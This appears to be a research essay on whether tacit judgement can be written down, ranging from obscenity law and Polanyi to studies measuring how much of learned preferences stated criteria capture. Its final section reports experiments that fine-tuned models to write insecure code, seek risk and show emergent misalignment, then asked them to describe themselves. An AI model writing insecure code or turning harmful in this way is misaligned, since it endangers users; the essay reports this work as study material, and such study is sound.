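After *Roth*, no majority of the justices agreed on a standard for obscenity for sixteen years. From 1967 the Court reversed convictions whenever at least five justices, each applying a separate test, thought the law protected the material, and it disposed of 31 cases this way. No definition could have matched every justice's verdicts, because the verdicts conflicted. This disagreement is one reason definitions failed, and it doesn't depend on the justices having hidden knowledge.

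A majority finally agreed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973). The defendant had advertised illustrated sex books by post, and five of his brochures reached a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the manager opened the envelope with his mother. The Court told juries to consider three matters:

- whether an average person, judging by the community's current standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest;
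- whether it shows or describes sexual conduct, of kinds that state law specifically defines, in a patently offensive way;
- whether the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The middle condition makes part of the rule explicit, since states must specify which conduct is covered. But jurors still judge what is prurient or offensive by the standards of their own community. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the country was too big and diverse for these standards to be "articulated for all 50 States in a single formulation", even if people agreed on them. He also accepted that different juries might reach different conclusions about the same material.

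A reader who doesn't know what people in Newport Beach find offensive can't use this test to sort new brochures, just as "leave an appropriate tip" doesn't help someone who has never tipped. The test may be sensible law, because it leaves the decision to people who share the standard. But it is weak evidence that the standard can't be put into words, because the Court didn't try to write down any one community's standard. At the trial, a police officer testified about California's standards after a statewide survey, so a partial description was evidently possible.

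Legislators have also tried to define obscenity without community standards. Senator Mike Lee's Interstate Obscenity Definition Act would drop those standards and set one definition for all states, while keeping two conditions similar to those in *Miller* (Reason, 2025). Lee had introduced the bill twice before without getting a committee hearing, and 404 Media later described the third version as stalled. Some opponents argued that the bill would make the definition broader and more subjective, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2025). Their objection has some force, because somebody would still have to decide what the remaining words cover.

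Avoiding obscenity is also easier than defining it. A person who never mentions sex to strangers will avoid almost all obscenity, along with much that isn't obscene. An agent that stays well away from the boundary could therefore have a routine that takes one sentence to state, even though courts have failed to define the boundary exactly.

### An exact rule with 126 clauses

Suppose an editor accepts a story when it has at least five of nine qualities, such as a surprising ending or a strong first line. Each quality is either present or absent, and appears in half of all stories, independently of the others. The editor always applies this rule but has never put it into words, and an observer tries to work it out from her decisions.

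The observer might try to predict the editor's decisions from one of the nine qualities. That quality decides the outcome only when the other eight split evenly, four present and four absent, which happens 27 per cent of the time. In the remaining 73 per cent, the other eight determine the decision, and the prediction is right only half the time. Overall, the prediction matches the editor's decision in 64 per cent of cases. Using the majority of three qualities raises agreement to 71 per cent, using five raises it to 79 per cent, and even using seven raises it to only 86 per cent.

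A more careful observer might list combinations that guarantee acceptance, beginning with "the first five qualities are all present". A complete list needs 126 such clauses, one for every way of choosing five qualities out of nine. No list of this kind can be shorter, because each set of five needs its own clause. Two stories with different sets of exactly five qualities share at most four. A clause that covered both could require only the shared qualities, so it would also cover a story with only those qualities, which the editor rejects. With twenty qualities and a threshold of eleven, the list would have 167,960 clauses.

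Yet "accept a story if it has at least five of the nine qualities" states the rule exactly. The description was long because its form allowed "and" and "or" but not counting.

The example also limits what follows from Wittgenstein's remarks on games. No feature appears in every accepted story, and two accepted stories may share only one, yet the rule can be stated briefly and exactly. Wittgenstein anticipated a similar reply, that every game has at least one feature from a long list, and dismissed it as playing with words. But a newcomer can use the five-of-nine rule to sort stories that nobody has judged yet, so it is more than wordplay. His more serious point is that "game" has no closed list of features to count, because people keep inventing new games.

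Counting also fails if the qualities have different weights. Suppose the first is worth 1 point, the second 2, and so on up to 9, and the editor accepts a story that scores at least 23 of the 45 points. The sentence about five qualities is now right in only 86 per cent of cases. A sentence about adding points is right in every case, but if the weights were irregular, it would have to list nine numbers. If a surprising ending counted only in short stories, the sentence would also need an exception. In the worst case, the observer has to write a table of all 512 combinations with a verdict for each.

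The list of a neural network's weights, with instructions for the arithmetic, is always an exact statement of its routine. A patient enough reader could use it to work out the network's answer, or its probabilities, for any new case. But reading out the weights of a model with eight billion of them, at one per second, would take about 250 years. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, point out that researchers already have this complete program of a network's behaviour and still do not consider it enough to understand the network. So the claim that a network's routine cannot be stated must mean that it cannot be stated at a length, or in terms, that people could use.

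### Missing words

Hewitt and colleagues think that some machine concepts have no counterpart in human language. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. One of their examples is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game of Go against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and AlphaGo won the game. The program may have recognised a general pattern on the board that human players had no concept for.

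Schut and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence from chess. They extracted concepts that seemed new to people from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the concepts were alien but learnable. The sample was small, but the study shows that people can learn such concepts. Because the grandmasters learned from positions and moves rather than definitions, the study leaves open whether anyone could have written the concepts down.

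The proposed remedy is to coin new words, which would be most useful where an old word misleads. In 2017 OpenAI found that a single activation in a network tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a new label would have reminded researchers that the network's category might differ from what people mean by sentiment.

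They also discuss the objection that existing words are enough. They concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though the description might be long and cumbersome. They reply that language without short words is hard to use. Without "house", people would have to describe a house every time, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good case for new vocabulary, but it makes the missing word a problem of length, much like the lack of counting in the editor's 126 clauses.

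A new word also has to get its meaning from something, such as a definition or a set of examples. If "quintal" means "having at least five of the nine qualities", a reader can use it because the definition was already available. If people learn the word only from stories an editor has labelled quintal or not, they may come to agree with the editor without ever seeing the rule stated. When researchers teach new words to models, the same question arises of whether the meaning comes from a definition or from examples.

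Hewitt and colleagues argue that successful words leave out detail so that they fit many situations. Nobody needs a word for the precise arrangement of the chairs around one table, for example. A useful word may therefore summarise a network's routine well and still misclassify some of its cases.

### The skill of applying a rule

Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) concerns a difficulty that no added sentence can remove. The Tortoise accepts two premises:

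- A: things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: the two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise doesn't accept the conclusion Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept a further statement, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C once Achilles has written it in his notebook, but he still doesn't accept Z. Achilles now needs D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, and so on without end. The Tortoise has plenty of premises but lacks the practice of drawing a conclusion from them.

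In the 1940s, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress to argue against the idea that all intelligent action requires consulting a rule and then applying it. A person can consult a rule well or badly, for instance by choosing one that doesn't fit the situation. If consulting a rule well required consulting another rule first, nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing that certain statements are true.

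Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can tell him to "always add the same amount", but he may misunderstand that as well. At some point people have to act on a rule without interpreting it further. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, concluded from similar considerations that "all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge" (quoted in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*).

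Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that people can apply what they know without a separate act of consulting it, so Ryle's regress never starts. On their account, knowing how to swim is knowing that a particular way of moving is a way to swim. Even if they are right, a swimmer might be able to pick out that way of moving only by demonstrating it.

The regress applies to every rule, even one as exact as "add 2", so it can't explain why some routines are harder to state than others. It does show that a statement is exact only for readers who already have certain skills. A language model's context can contain premises A, B and C, but whether the model concludes Z still depends on its weights. A reader may misapply a statement because it left something out or because the reader lacks an ordinary skill, and only the omission counts against the statement.

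### Knowledge that belongs to a group

Polanyi started from the observation that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how. A witness can communicate a face by assembling a likeness from a police kit of drawn noses and hairlines, but has to match each drawing against a remembered whole. Polanyi summed this up as "we can know more than we can tell". His sense of "tacit" concerns what people can put into words, whereas the sense Budding takes from Martin Davies concerns how a rule produces behaviour.

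Some of Polanyi's examples are skills that other people can describe. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle. For a given angle of imbalance, the rider must steer along a curve whose radius grows with the square of the speed. At an angle of 10 degrees, the radius is about 14 metres at 5 metres a second and about 58 metres at twice that speed. Cyclists follow the formula without knowing it, and learning it wouldn't help a beginner much, though it could be useful to an engineer building a robot.

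Polanyi also described a pianist who falters when focusing on their fingers. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* distinguishes tacit knowledge that a new question can bring out from tacit knowledge that disappears when made fully explicit, and treats the pianist as an example of the second kind. But the pianist falters because they are playing and observing at the same time. An observer with a slow-motion camera could describe the same movements without disturbing them.

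The sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is unstated for ordinary reasons, such as secrecy or a failure to realise what others need to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, depends on the body. Collective tacit knowledge, such as when to give way in the traffic of a particular city, belongs to a society, and individuals acquire it only by taking part.

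*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) shows how relational knowledge can become explicit. Early builders of a type of carbon dioxide laser worked from circuit diagrams and naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. A group with a working laser had mounted the capacitor upside down just above the upper electrode. People who spent time with that group copied the arrangement, in some cases without knowing why it mattered. It kept one lead short, which gave the lead low inductance, meaning that it did little to resist a sudden change of current. Researchers later explained the difference in terms of the lead's length and inductance, putting into words what laboratories had passed on by copying.

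Collins and Thorne illustrate collective knowledge with a survey that Collins published in 2014. He sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper that attacked the usual design of their detectors, and asked whether they would follow it up. They said they would not, for reasons that included the unfamiliar author and journal, aspects of the style, and the unfashionableness of attacks on relativity. The authors and citations also seemed to come from one small circle. An index could measure such self-citation, but it is hard to say how much is too much, since Collins and Thorne's own paper cites Collins many times.

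Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements largely by talking within small groups of specialists, and that language models have no access to those conversations. They acknowledge that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources, and that a model able to handle speech could in principle join such a group. But they say it would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, which Collins himself lacks after 45 years among these physicists.

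This argument is mainly about how someone can acquire the knowledge. It doesn't show that the knowledge can't be written down, although a written version might soon be out of date. A list of topics that physicists consider exhausted could be accurate this year and wrong in five years. A rule that changes with its community has to be restated repeatedly, even if each version is exact.

A language model's weights do not change while people use it, so whatever it has absorbed from a community stays fixed even as the community changes. This may still be hard to describe, but the community's changes no longer add to the difficulty. Large groups may still be harder to describe than small ones. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* found that stated criteria fell further behind trained models when more people took part in a judgement. The paper connects this finding with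 Collins's collective knowledge but does not claim to have measured tacit knowledge.

### Experiments on people who cannot explain themselves

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber reported a laboratory method for studying unstated rules. He drew a diagram of points connected by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Following the arrows from the entrance to an exit produced a valid string of letters. Participants memorised some of these strings without being told that there was a rule. Reber then told them that a rule existed and asked them to sort new strings as valid or invalid. In experiments of this type, people typically sort about two thirds of the strings correctly, compared with half by guessing, but they say little about the rules. Reber took this as evidence that people had implicitly learned an abstract structure.

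David Shanks and Mark St. John challenged that interpretation in a 1994 review. They argued that a test of awareness must cover the information that people actually use and be sensitive enough to detect whatever they consciously know. Many participants seemed to rely on familiar pairs and triplets of letters, which often give the right answer. Someone who can't describe Reber's diagram may still say that a string looked wrong because it began with an unusual pair. Shanks and St. John concluded that the experiments had not established unconscious learning.

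Reber had found in 1969 that some of the learning carried over when he replaced the letters but kept the diagram, which familiar letter pairs can't explain. But participants may have noticed patterns of repetition, such as a letter appearing three times in a row, which stay the same when the letters change. Neither result settles the dispute over what they learned. Whichever account is right, Reber had drawn a complete statement of the grammar before the experiment began.

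Haidt's work on moral dumbfounding, which Leibo and colleagues cite, is the other well-known case. In one story, an adult brother and sister, Mark and Julie, have sex once, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Many participants call this wrong and mention harms such as disabled children. When the interviewer points out that the story excludes these harms, some admit that they have no reason but still call it wrong.

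Edward Royzman and colleagues examined the same story in 2015 and found that many participants thought the relationship might well cause harm, despite the story's assurances. For these participants, harm was a real reason that the interviewer merely refused to accept. Once the researchers took account of this, very few participants still counted as dumbfounded. Later work by Cillian McHugh and colleagues suggests that dumbfounding does occur, but that its frequency depends heavily on how researchers define it.

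Even genuinely dumbfounded participants may be able to state their rule. "Sex between siblings is wrong" predicts their verdict on Mark and Julie, and probably on most similar stories. They lack a justification for the rule, which is different from being unable to state it, and Haidt's interviews mainly tested whether participants could justify their verdicts.

### Unstated and unstatable

Justice William Brennan wrote the opinion in *Roth*, and over the next sixteen years he tried several other definitions of obscenity. By 1973 he had decided that no wording could adequately separate obscene material from protected speech, and he dissented in *Miller*. His experience is good evidence that obscenity is hard to define, but it doesn't establish that a definition is impossible, since he and his colleagues all worked with the vocabulary of constitutional law and with conflicting verdicts.

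Some rules provably have no short statement. The editor's nine qualities can combine in 512 ways, so there are 2⁵¹² possible rules for accepting or rejecting stories. In any one code, there are fewer than 2⁵⁰⁰ statements shorter than 500 binary digits (about 60 typed characters), so fewer than one rule in 4,000 has a statement that short. Most of the others need a statement nearly as long as the full table. But the rules that editors and trained networks use are not chosen at random. The networks that learned modular addition could have stored an arbitrary table, but they learned a procedure that can be described in a few lines.

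Showing that a particular rule has no short statement is much harder. It can be done when only very restricted forms of description are allowed, as in the proof that the editor's rule needs 126 clauses. For descriptions in general, Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that any consistent set of axioms has a length limit beyond which it can't be used to prove that a particular object lacks a shorter description, even though nearly all long objects do lack one.

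To be useful, a claim that a routine can't be stated must specify how long the statement may be, what vocabulary it may use and who will read it. "Nobody could write a page that lets a newcomer predict nine in ten of Stewart's verdicts" is such a claim, and anyone could refute it by writing that page.

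## How much of a learned judgement can be written down?

Until recently, only people could try to write rules that predict someone else's judgements. Language models can now read thousands of past decisions, propose rules that might explain them and apply those rules to new cases, so researchers can test far more wordings than they could write by hand. This method needs only examples of the judgements, not the judges' explanations of them.

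### From choices to principles

Developers often train chatbots on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. In a method called constitutional AI, they instead write a list of principles, and a model uses it to judge answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reversed this method by looking for a list that would explain choices people had already made. A language model read each pair and proposed reasons for the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program grouped similar proposals and kept one from each group. The model then judged the pairs by each principle separately, and the researchers kept the principles whose matches with people's choices outnumbered mismatches by the widest margin.

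The researchers used 65 pairs to find the principles and 65 others to test them. The principles made little difference on ordinary human preferences, because GPT-4o already chose much as people do. The researchers therefore reversed every label, so that the worse answer counted as better. GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed labels without the principles and 66 per cent with them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 324 pairs to find the principles and 324 to test them, the figures were 34 and 61 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles.

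If GPT-4o's choices without the principles match 27 per cent of the reversed labels, the opposite choices match 73 per cent. The much shorter instruction "pick the answer you would normally reject" could therefore do better than the whole list of principles, but only for a reader that already has GPT-4o's usual preferences.

We can't tell from 66 per cent agreement how much the list leaves out, because people's choices are partly random. Training a model directly on the choices, without requiring it to use words, is one way to estimate what is achievable. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, did this for seven datasets of paired answers. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Their trained model averaged 0.766, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives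 1.

They then built a predictor that people could inspect. A small network called a sparse autoencoder represented the difference between two answers using 32 features, of which about four were active for a typical pair. Predictions from these features had an average AUC of 0.672, achieving 67 per cent of the trained model's improvement over guessing. GPT-5 wrote a short description of each feature. On the chatbot-comparison site LMArena, for example, answers that refused the user's request were 31 percentage points less likely to win.

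But the predictor used the features' numerical values, not their descriptions. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions are incomplete, since a short phrase rarely captures exactly when and how strongly a feature is active. Their 67 per cent is therefore the share of the signal captured by the values of a few features that can be described in words, and a reader with only the descriptions might recover less.

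### Programs, written criteria and examples

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* makes the same kind of comparison with written criteria on a much larger scale. Alexander Spangher and colleagues collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields: software, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. They used records of what people had already done, such as accepting a paper, merging a change to a program or upvoting a joke, rather than asking anyone to rate the texts. The records contain 317 million judgements. Only about 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes, and nearly all the rest come from totals such as the number of upvotes. The researchers used these texts and records to make 42 tasks in which a model has to predict an outcome from the text.

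They compared three predictors on each task:

- The **program predictor** uses only checks that a computer can run, such as whether a change to some code makes a failing test pass.
- The **criteria predictor** adds criteria stated in words, such as "no stumbles read aloud; rhythm holds". A language model, called the judge, scores each text on each criterion.
- The **full predictor** is a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the texts and their outcomes. The researchers trained it with and without the criteria scores and reported whichever version did better.

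The articulability gap is the full predictor's AUC minus the criteria predictor's. For upvotes on stories from a Reddit forum, the full predictor scored 0.792 and the criteria predictor 0.665, a gap of 0.127. The criteria predictor was 0.165 above chance (0.5), which is 57 per cent of the full predictor's 0.292. The researchers call this percentage the articulated share.

The criteria predictor has an advantage over a page of criteria because another trained model learns from labelled texts how much each criterion counts and how the scores combine. To give a newcomer the same information, the page would also have to explain both.

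### Clues that have nothing to do with quality

A model trained on outcomes will use anything that predicts them. For example, horror prompts might attract both more first-person stories and more upvotes. The full predictor would then favour first-person stories, which would widen the gap for a reason unrelated to the stories' quality.

Spangher and colleagues looked for features that predict an outcome without reflecting the quality of the text. One test scrambles the word order. A criterion about pacing should then stop predicting the outcome, and if it doesn't, it probably depends on vocabulary. Another test checks whether a feature still predicts success among texts of the same genre, length or date. Finally, they used a language model to classify whether the feature concerns the work itself or only its circumstances. To check the procedure, they added a footnote mark to 55 per cent of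 the successful jokes and 15 per cent of the unsuccessful ones, and the procedure detected the mark.

The researchers deleted false clues from the texts where they could. Otherwise they compared only texts that shared the same clue, or subtracted the clue's estimated effect from the predictors' scores. For story upvotes, removing up to 70 false clues lowered the full predictor's AUC from 0.79 to 0.74, towards an estimated limit of 0.73. The 57 per cent above is based on 0.79. Using 0.74 instead, the criteria's share would be about 70 per cent, although the paper's own range goes up to only 66 per cent.

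### Criteria that nobody has found

A gap could also appear because the list of criteria is too short. To build the list, the researchers showed a language model labelled texts and asked for criteria that would predict the labels. They then showed it texts that the current list got wrong and asked for more. They also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. For story upvotes, expanding the list from 8 to 144 criteria raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and it appeared to level off at 0.668.

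To estimate what further searching might add, they borrowed a method from ecology. Biologists who want to know how many animals live in a forest catch some, mark them, release them and set the traps again. If most of the second catch already carries marks, few animals remain to be found. Here the animals are criteria. Let μ be the fraction of proposals in the latest round that nobody had made before, and let G be the improvement in AUC that the search has brought so far. The estimated limit on what remains is

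G × μ / (1 − μ)

For story upvotes, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, so further searching should add at most about 0.009. The formula relies on valuable criteria tending to turn up early, so it doesn't account for a very good criterion that the search hardly ever proposes. To close the gap on this task, a single missing criterion would have to add at least 22 times as much as the most productive round of the search.

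The researchers tested the formula by treating earlier searches as if they had stopped sooner and comparing the predicted limit with what later rounds added. According to a footnote in the main text, the limit held in all 30 tests, but the appendix lists only 18 successes and two borderline cases. Most of the failures came from early rounds. For searches stopped after at least three rounds, the limit held in 13 of 16 tests.

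As a harder test, the researchers ran published programs for finding criteria on the same data and added the results to their own list. On story upvotes, this raised the AUC by 0.038, about four times the supposed limit, and the gain exceeded the limit on ten of thirteen tasks. The formula estimates what more rounds of the same search would find, so it is a poor guide to what a different search would find.

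Spangher and colleagues revised their estimate accordingly, taking the better of their own list and the combined one and adding the limit from the formula. This reduced the average unstated share on those thirteen tasks from 38 per cent to 21 per cent, so nearly half of the gap they had measured with their own list came from missing criteria. Even all together, the criteria actually found did not perform as well as the full predictor on any task.

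### Results by field

According to the paper's summary, stated criteria account for at least 85 per cent of the predictable preference in software, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 per cent in humour, fiction and peer review. These figures can't apply to every task in a field, because the same paper reports gaps of up to 26 per cent in mathematics and 28 per cent in software. The percentages vary even more in the comparison that includes criteria from other search methods. The percentages below are calculated from the AUCs in that comparison, with the criteria at their estimated best.

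| Outcome to predict | Field | Criteria | Full predictor | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on the BBC's most-read list | Journalism | 0.827 | 0.822 | All |
| Public comments that led to a change in a US federal rule | Law | 0.633 | 0.634 | 99% |
| Contest solutions that follow the reference approach | Mathematics | 0.772 | 0.782 | 96% |
| Upvotes on jokes | Humour | 0.734 | 0.747 | 95% |
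| Upvotes on stories | Fiction | 0.712 | 0.792 | 73% |
| Press releases that news outlets picked up | Journalism | 0.692 | 0.774 | 70% |
| Citations of research papers | Academia | 0.766 | 0.884 | 69% |
| Answers that the person asking accepted | Mathematics | 0.576 | 0.644 | 53% |
| Tweets that a comedy show's staff picked | Humour | 0.579 | 0.732 | 34% |

Mathematics and humour each appear near both ends, which helps explain why the paper's introduction puts humour in the less articulable group and then, in the same paragraph, calls it "highly articulable". The second description rests mainly on joke upvotes, for which the main text gives a share of about 85 per cent, the boundary between the two groups. The staff picks look quite different, but they are weak evidence. That sample has only 924 tweets, of which the staff chose 80, and in another table in the paper, the criteria's limit on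 the same task is 0.804, above the full predictor's score. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the scores coming from different samples.

I also hesitate to conclude that people can explain jokes. One of the two strongest criteria for joke upvotes was "virality/shareability". A judge that can already tell which jokes people will share needs little theory of humour to apply this criterion, and a reader who can't tell would learn almost nothing from it. That reader would learn much more about how a joke works from the other strong criterion, misdirection followed by a reveal.

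Programs did worse than criteria in every field, capturing between 13 and 80 per cent of the predictable preference. Automatic checks of correctness hardly predicted which mathematical answers people accepted (AUC at most 0.55), while criteria such as "every inference warranted, no jumps" reached about 0.65. People who ask a question want an answer they can follow, and a correct answer can still be hard to follow.

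### Many judges

The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in the decision. Across 28 tasks, the rank correlation between the number of judges and the size of the gap was 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match in ordering and 0 is no relation. Experts' selections were generally the easiest to put into words and community votes the hardest. For stories, the criteria did as well as the full predictor on expert best-of lists. In academic research the differences were small, with articulated shares of 64 per cent for prizes, 61 per cent for acceptance and 58 per cent for citations.

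This fits Collins's idea of collective knowledge, but there may be a more mundane explanation. Vote totals depend not only on taste but also on when a text appeared, how many people saw it and which texts surrounded it. The researchers removed the influences of this kind that they could identify, but tasks with thousands of voters differ from tasks with three judges in many other ways. They also considered whether the gap arises because a large crowd mixes groups with opposing standards. Using separate criteria for each identifiable subgroup barely changed the gap, which was 0.126 instead of 0.124 for story upvotes.

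### What the criteria miss

The full predictor evidently uses something in the texts that the criteria don't measure, rather than just combining the same criteria more skilfully. The researchers could only partly reconstruct its scores from the criteria scores, with a rank correlation of 0.56. The part they couldn't reconstruct was not random, because it accounted for 85 per cent of the gap.

For each task, two people examined 50 texts that the full predictor rated highly and the criteria predictor didn't, and compared them with texts on which the predictors agreed more closely. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or surprise at the end, or a new idea. They could name these qualities but found them hard to describe further. New criteria based on such observations closed no more than 0.025 of the gap.

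Novelty is a special case because the word may describe the criterion well enough. "Unlike the other stories on this forum" is clear, but the judge can't apply it because it is shown only one story at a time, whereas the full predictor was trained on thousands of stories from the same forum. Part of the gap could therefore come from information the judge lacks, and giving it a sample of the other stories might help more than defining novelty better.

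The meaning of a criterion also depends on the judge. If the criterion is whether a proof is elegant, the judge's own weights determine what counts as elegant. On one mathematics task and one programming task, the researchers replaced the judge with models from other families. The criteria predictor's overall AUC changed by at most 0.031, and combining all seven judges improved on the original judge by only 0.004 on one task and 0.005 on the other. But the judges often disagreed about individual criteria, applying the same words to different features of the text. For a typical mathematics criterion, the correlation between a replacement's ranking of the answers and the original judge's ranking was between 0.16 and 0.45, depending on the model.

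So changing the judge made little difference among the models tested. The largest replacement was Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024. The researchers excluded models that reason at length before answering, because their scoring method required an immediate one-word verdict. A judge that could reread a story, compare it with others and reason before scoring it might well narrow the gap. No specialist wrote criteria for the study, and a good editor might supply some that all the automatic searches missed.

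People who share a written standard can also read it differently. The paper cites work by Daniel Ho, one of its authors, in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60 per cent of the time. Reviewing one another's inspections reduced the disagreement, but adding more rules did not.

Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the gap but did not call it tacit knowledge. The gap is the difference between one trained model and one list used by one reader. If a developer is about to replace human choices with a rubric, a large gap is still a useful warning that the rubric may leave out much of what people responded to, whatever the reason.

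### Choosing by the stated criteria

The omission matters when a system uses the criteria to choose. People had selected a favourite from each group of texts, and the researchers had each predictor do the same. The full predictor chose the human favourite more often than the criteria predictor in 13 of 16 tasks. When the two picked different research papers, the full predictor's choice was the highly cited one 4.4 times as often as the criteria predictor's. The ratio was only 1.4 for accepted answers in mathematics.

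They also asked what happens when developers optimise for stated criteria, as when they train a chatbot against a rubric. They had three models write 18 responses to each prompt under varied instructions, then used both predictors to rank these together with human responses. They did not train any model against the criteria. On average, the full predictor's top-ranked response came at about the 70th percentile of the criteria predictor's ranking, while the criteria predictor's top-ranked response came at about the 60th percentile of the full predictor's.

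One prompt asked for a story about a necromancer. The criteria predictor's top-ranked story was a scene between a master and an apprentice. Half of it was dialogue, and it got top marks for rising tension and payoff but none for voice. The full predictor's top-ranked story was a quiet first-person account with no dialogue, which got top marks for voice but none for rising tension or payoff. Each predictor ranked the other's top story around tenth out of 22.

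Selecting by criteria may therefore favour texts that satisfy a rubric but lack other things readers like. But nobody asked readers about these stories, so the only evidence of a loss is the full predictor's own ranking. Some of the asymmetry is also expected, because the full predictor can learn most of what the criteria measure from the texts, while the criteria predictor has no access to the texts' other qualities. It would be much more informative to train one model against the rubric and another against the full predictor, then have people compare the results.

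### When a model describes what experts do

Experts might be the obvious people to write the missing criteria. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) compared experts' and a model's accounts of how expert maths tutors respond when a child makes a mistake. Earlier interviews with four expert tutors had produced a three-step decision process. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 short conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and asked it to write down the experts' thinking. One typical version had eight steps, including "Acknowledge the Student's Effort".

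In their first study, GPT-4o replied to 122 new mistakes using one set of steps or the other. It then rated the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, for caring and for how human they sounded. Replies based on the steps it had drawn from the conversations scored on average 0.25 points higher than replies based on the experts' account, and 0.68 points higher than replies the experts had written themselves.

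The second study tested people who had never tutored maths. Each group had between 85 and 99 participants, who read one set of steps, or none, and replied to five mistakes. Without guidance, their replies scored 0.84 points lower than the experts'. With the experts' account, they scored 0.43 points lower. With the model's account, they scored 0.09 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

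GPT-4o wrote the steps, used them and marked the results, so its marks might be biased. As a check, eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.71). The main results also held when the researchers repeated the first study with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but not with the older Claude 3 Haiku, whose steps did not help at all.

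I think the title overstates the results. Novices given the model's steps outscored those given the experts' account because their replies were more caring; usefulness did not differ significantly. About 60 per cent of the replies based on the model's steps opened with something like "Good try". The experts had mentioned encouragement in their interviews, but only as one option among ten, so novices could easily overlook it. The model may have helped by making it a definite step near the top of the list. Teaching tips from a college website, not specific to any subject, led to replies that scored as well overall as those based on the model's steps but were less useful for correcting the mistake.

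Good advice also differs from an exact description of what experts do. A perfect description of the tutors' routine would lead a reader to reply as the tutors did, with the same strengths and faults, so replies that score well above the tutors' must depart from their practice somewhere. Cho and colleagues measured how good the replies were, not how often the steps led readers to the same kind of response as the tutor, such as giving a hint where the tutor gave one.

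## Can a model state a rule that training put into its weights?

GPT-4o read 320 conversations before it described how expert tutors work. A fine-tuned model usually has no examples of its behaviour in its context when someone asks about its habits, so a correct description has to come from its weights. Researchers can check the description because they chose the training examples and know what behaviour the examples taught.

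### Describing a trained habit

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that displayed a behaviour without naming it, then asked the models about it. Some models learned to choose the riskier of two lotteries, others to write code with security holes, and others to play the word game Make Me Say. The models could often describe what they had learned. A model trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure", according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

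The models saw no examples of the behaviour while answering, so they could not infer it from their own choices. Their fine-tuning examples also contained no sentence such as "GPT-4o is risk-seeking" for them to repeat. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), this leaves two explanations. Either the models have some access to their tendencies, or the training that made them seek risks also made them describe themselves as risk-seeking. The second doesn't require the model to examine anything, since a single steering vector could change both its choices and its self-descriptions.

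The questions can also supply much of the answer. When Bozoukov and colleagues repeated the three tasks, some of their questions offered only two answers, such as risk or safety, and one about the word game listed ten words to choose from. Their tables omit the models' scores before fine-tuning, so they don't show how often the models would have given the right answers anyway. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) similarly note that in the original experiments, the descriptions were mostly structured, or the researchers measured the probability of a word they had picked beforehand, such as "risky".

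A broader trait gives a similar result. Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers to trivia questions, or on insecure code, can make the model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) produced this effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1, then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they scored the models' replies to 320 provocative prompts and had the models rate themselves. In one version of the self-rating, the model had to answer an unrelated question in one language if it was good and in another if it was evil.

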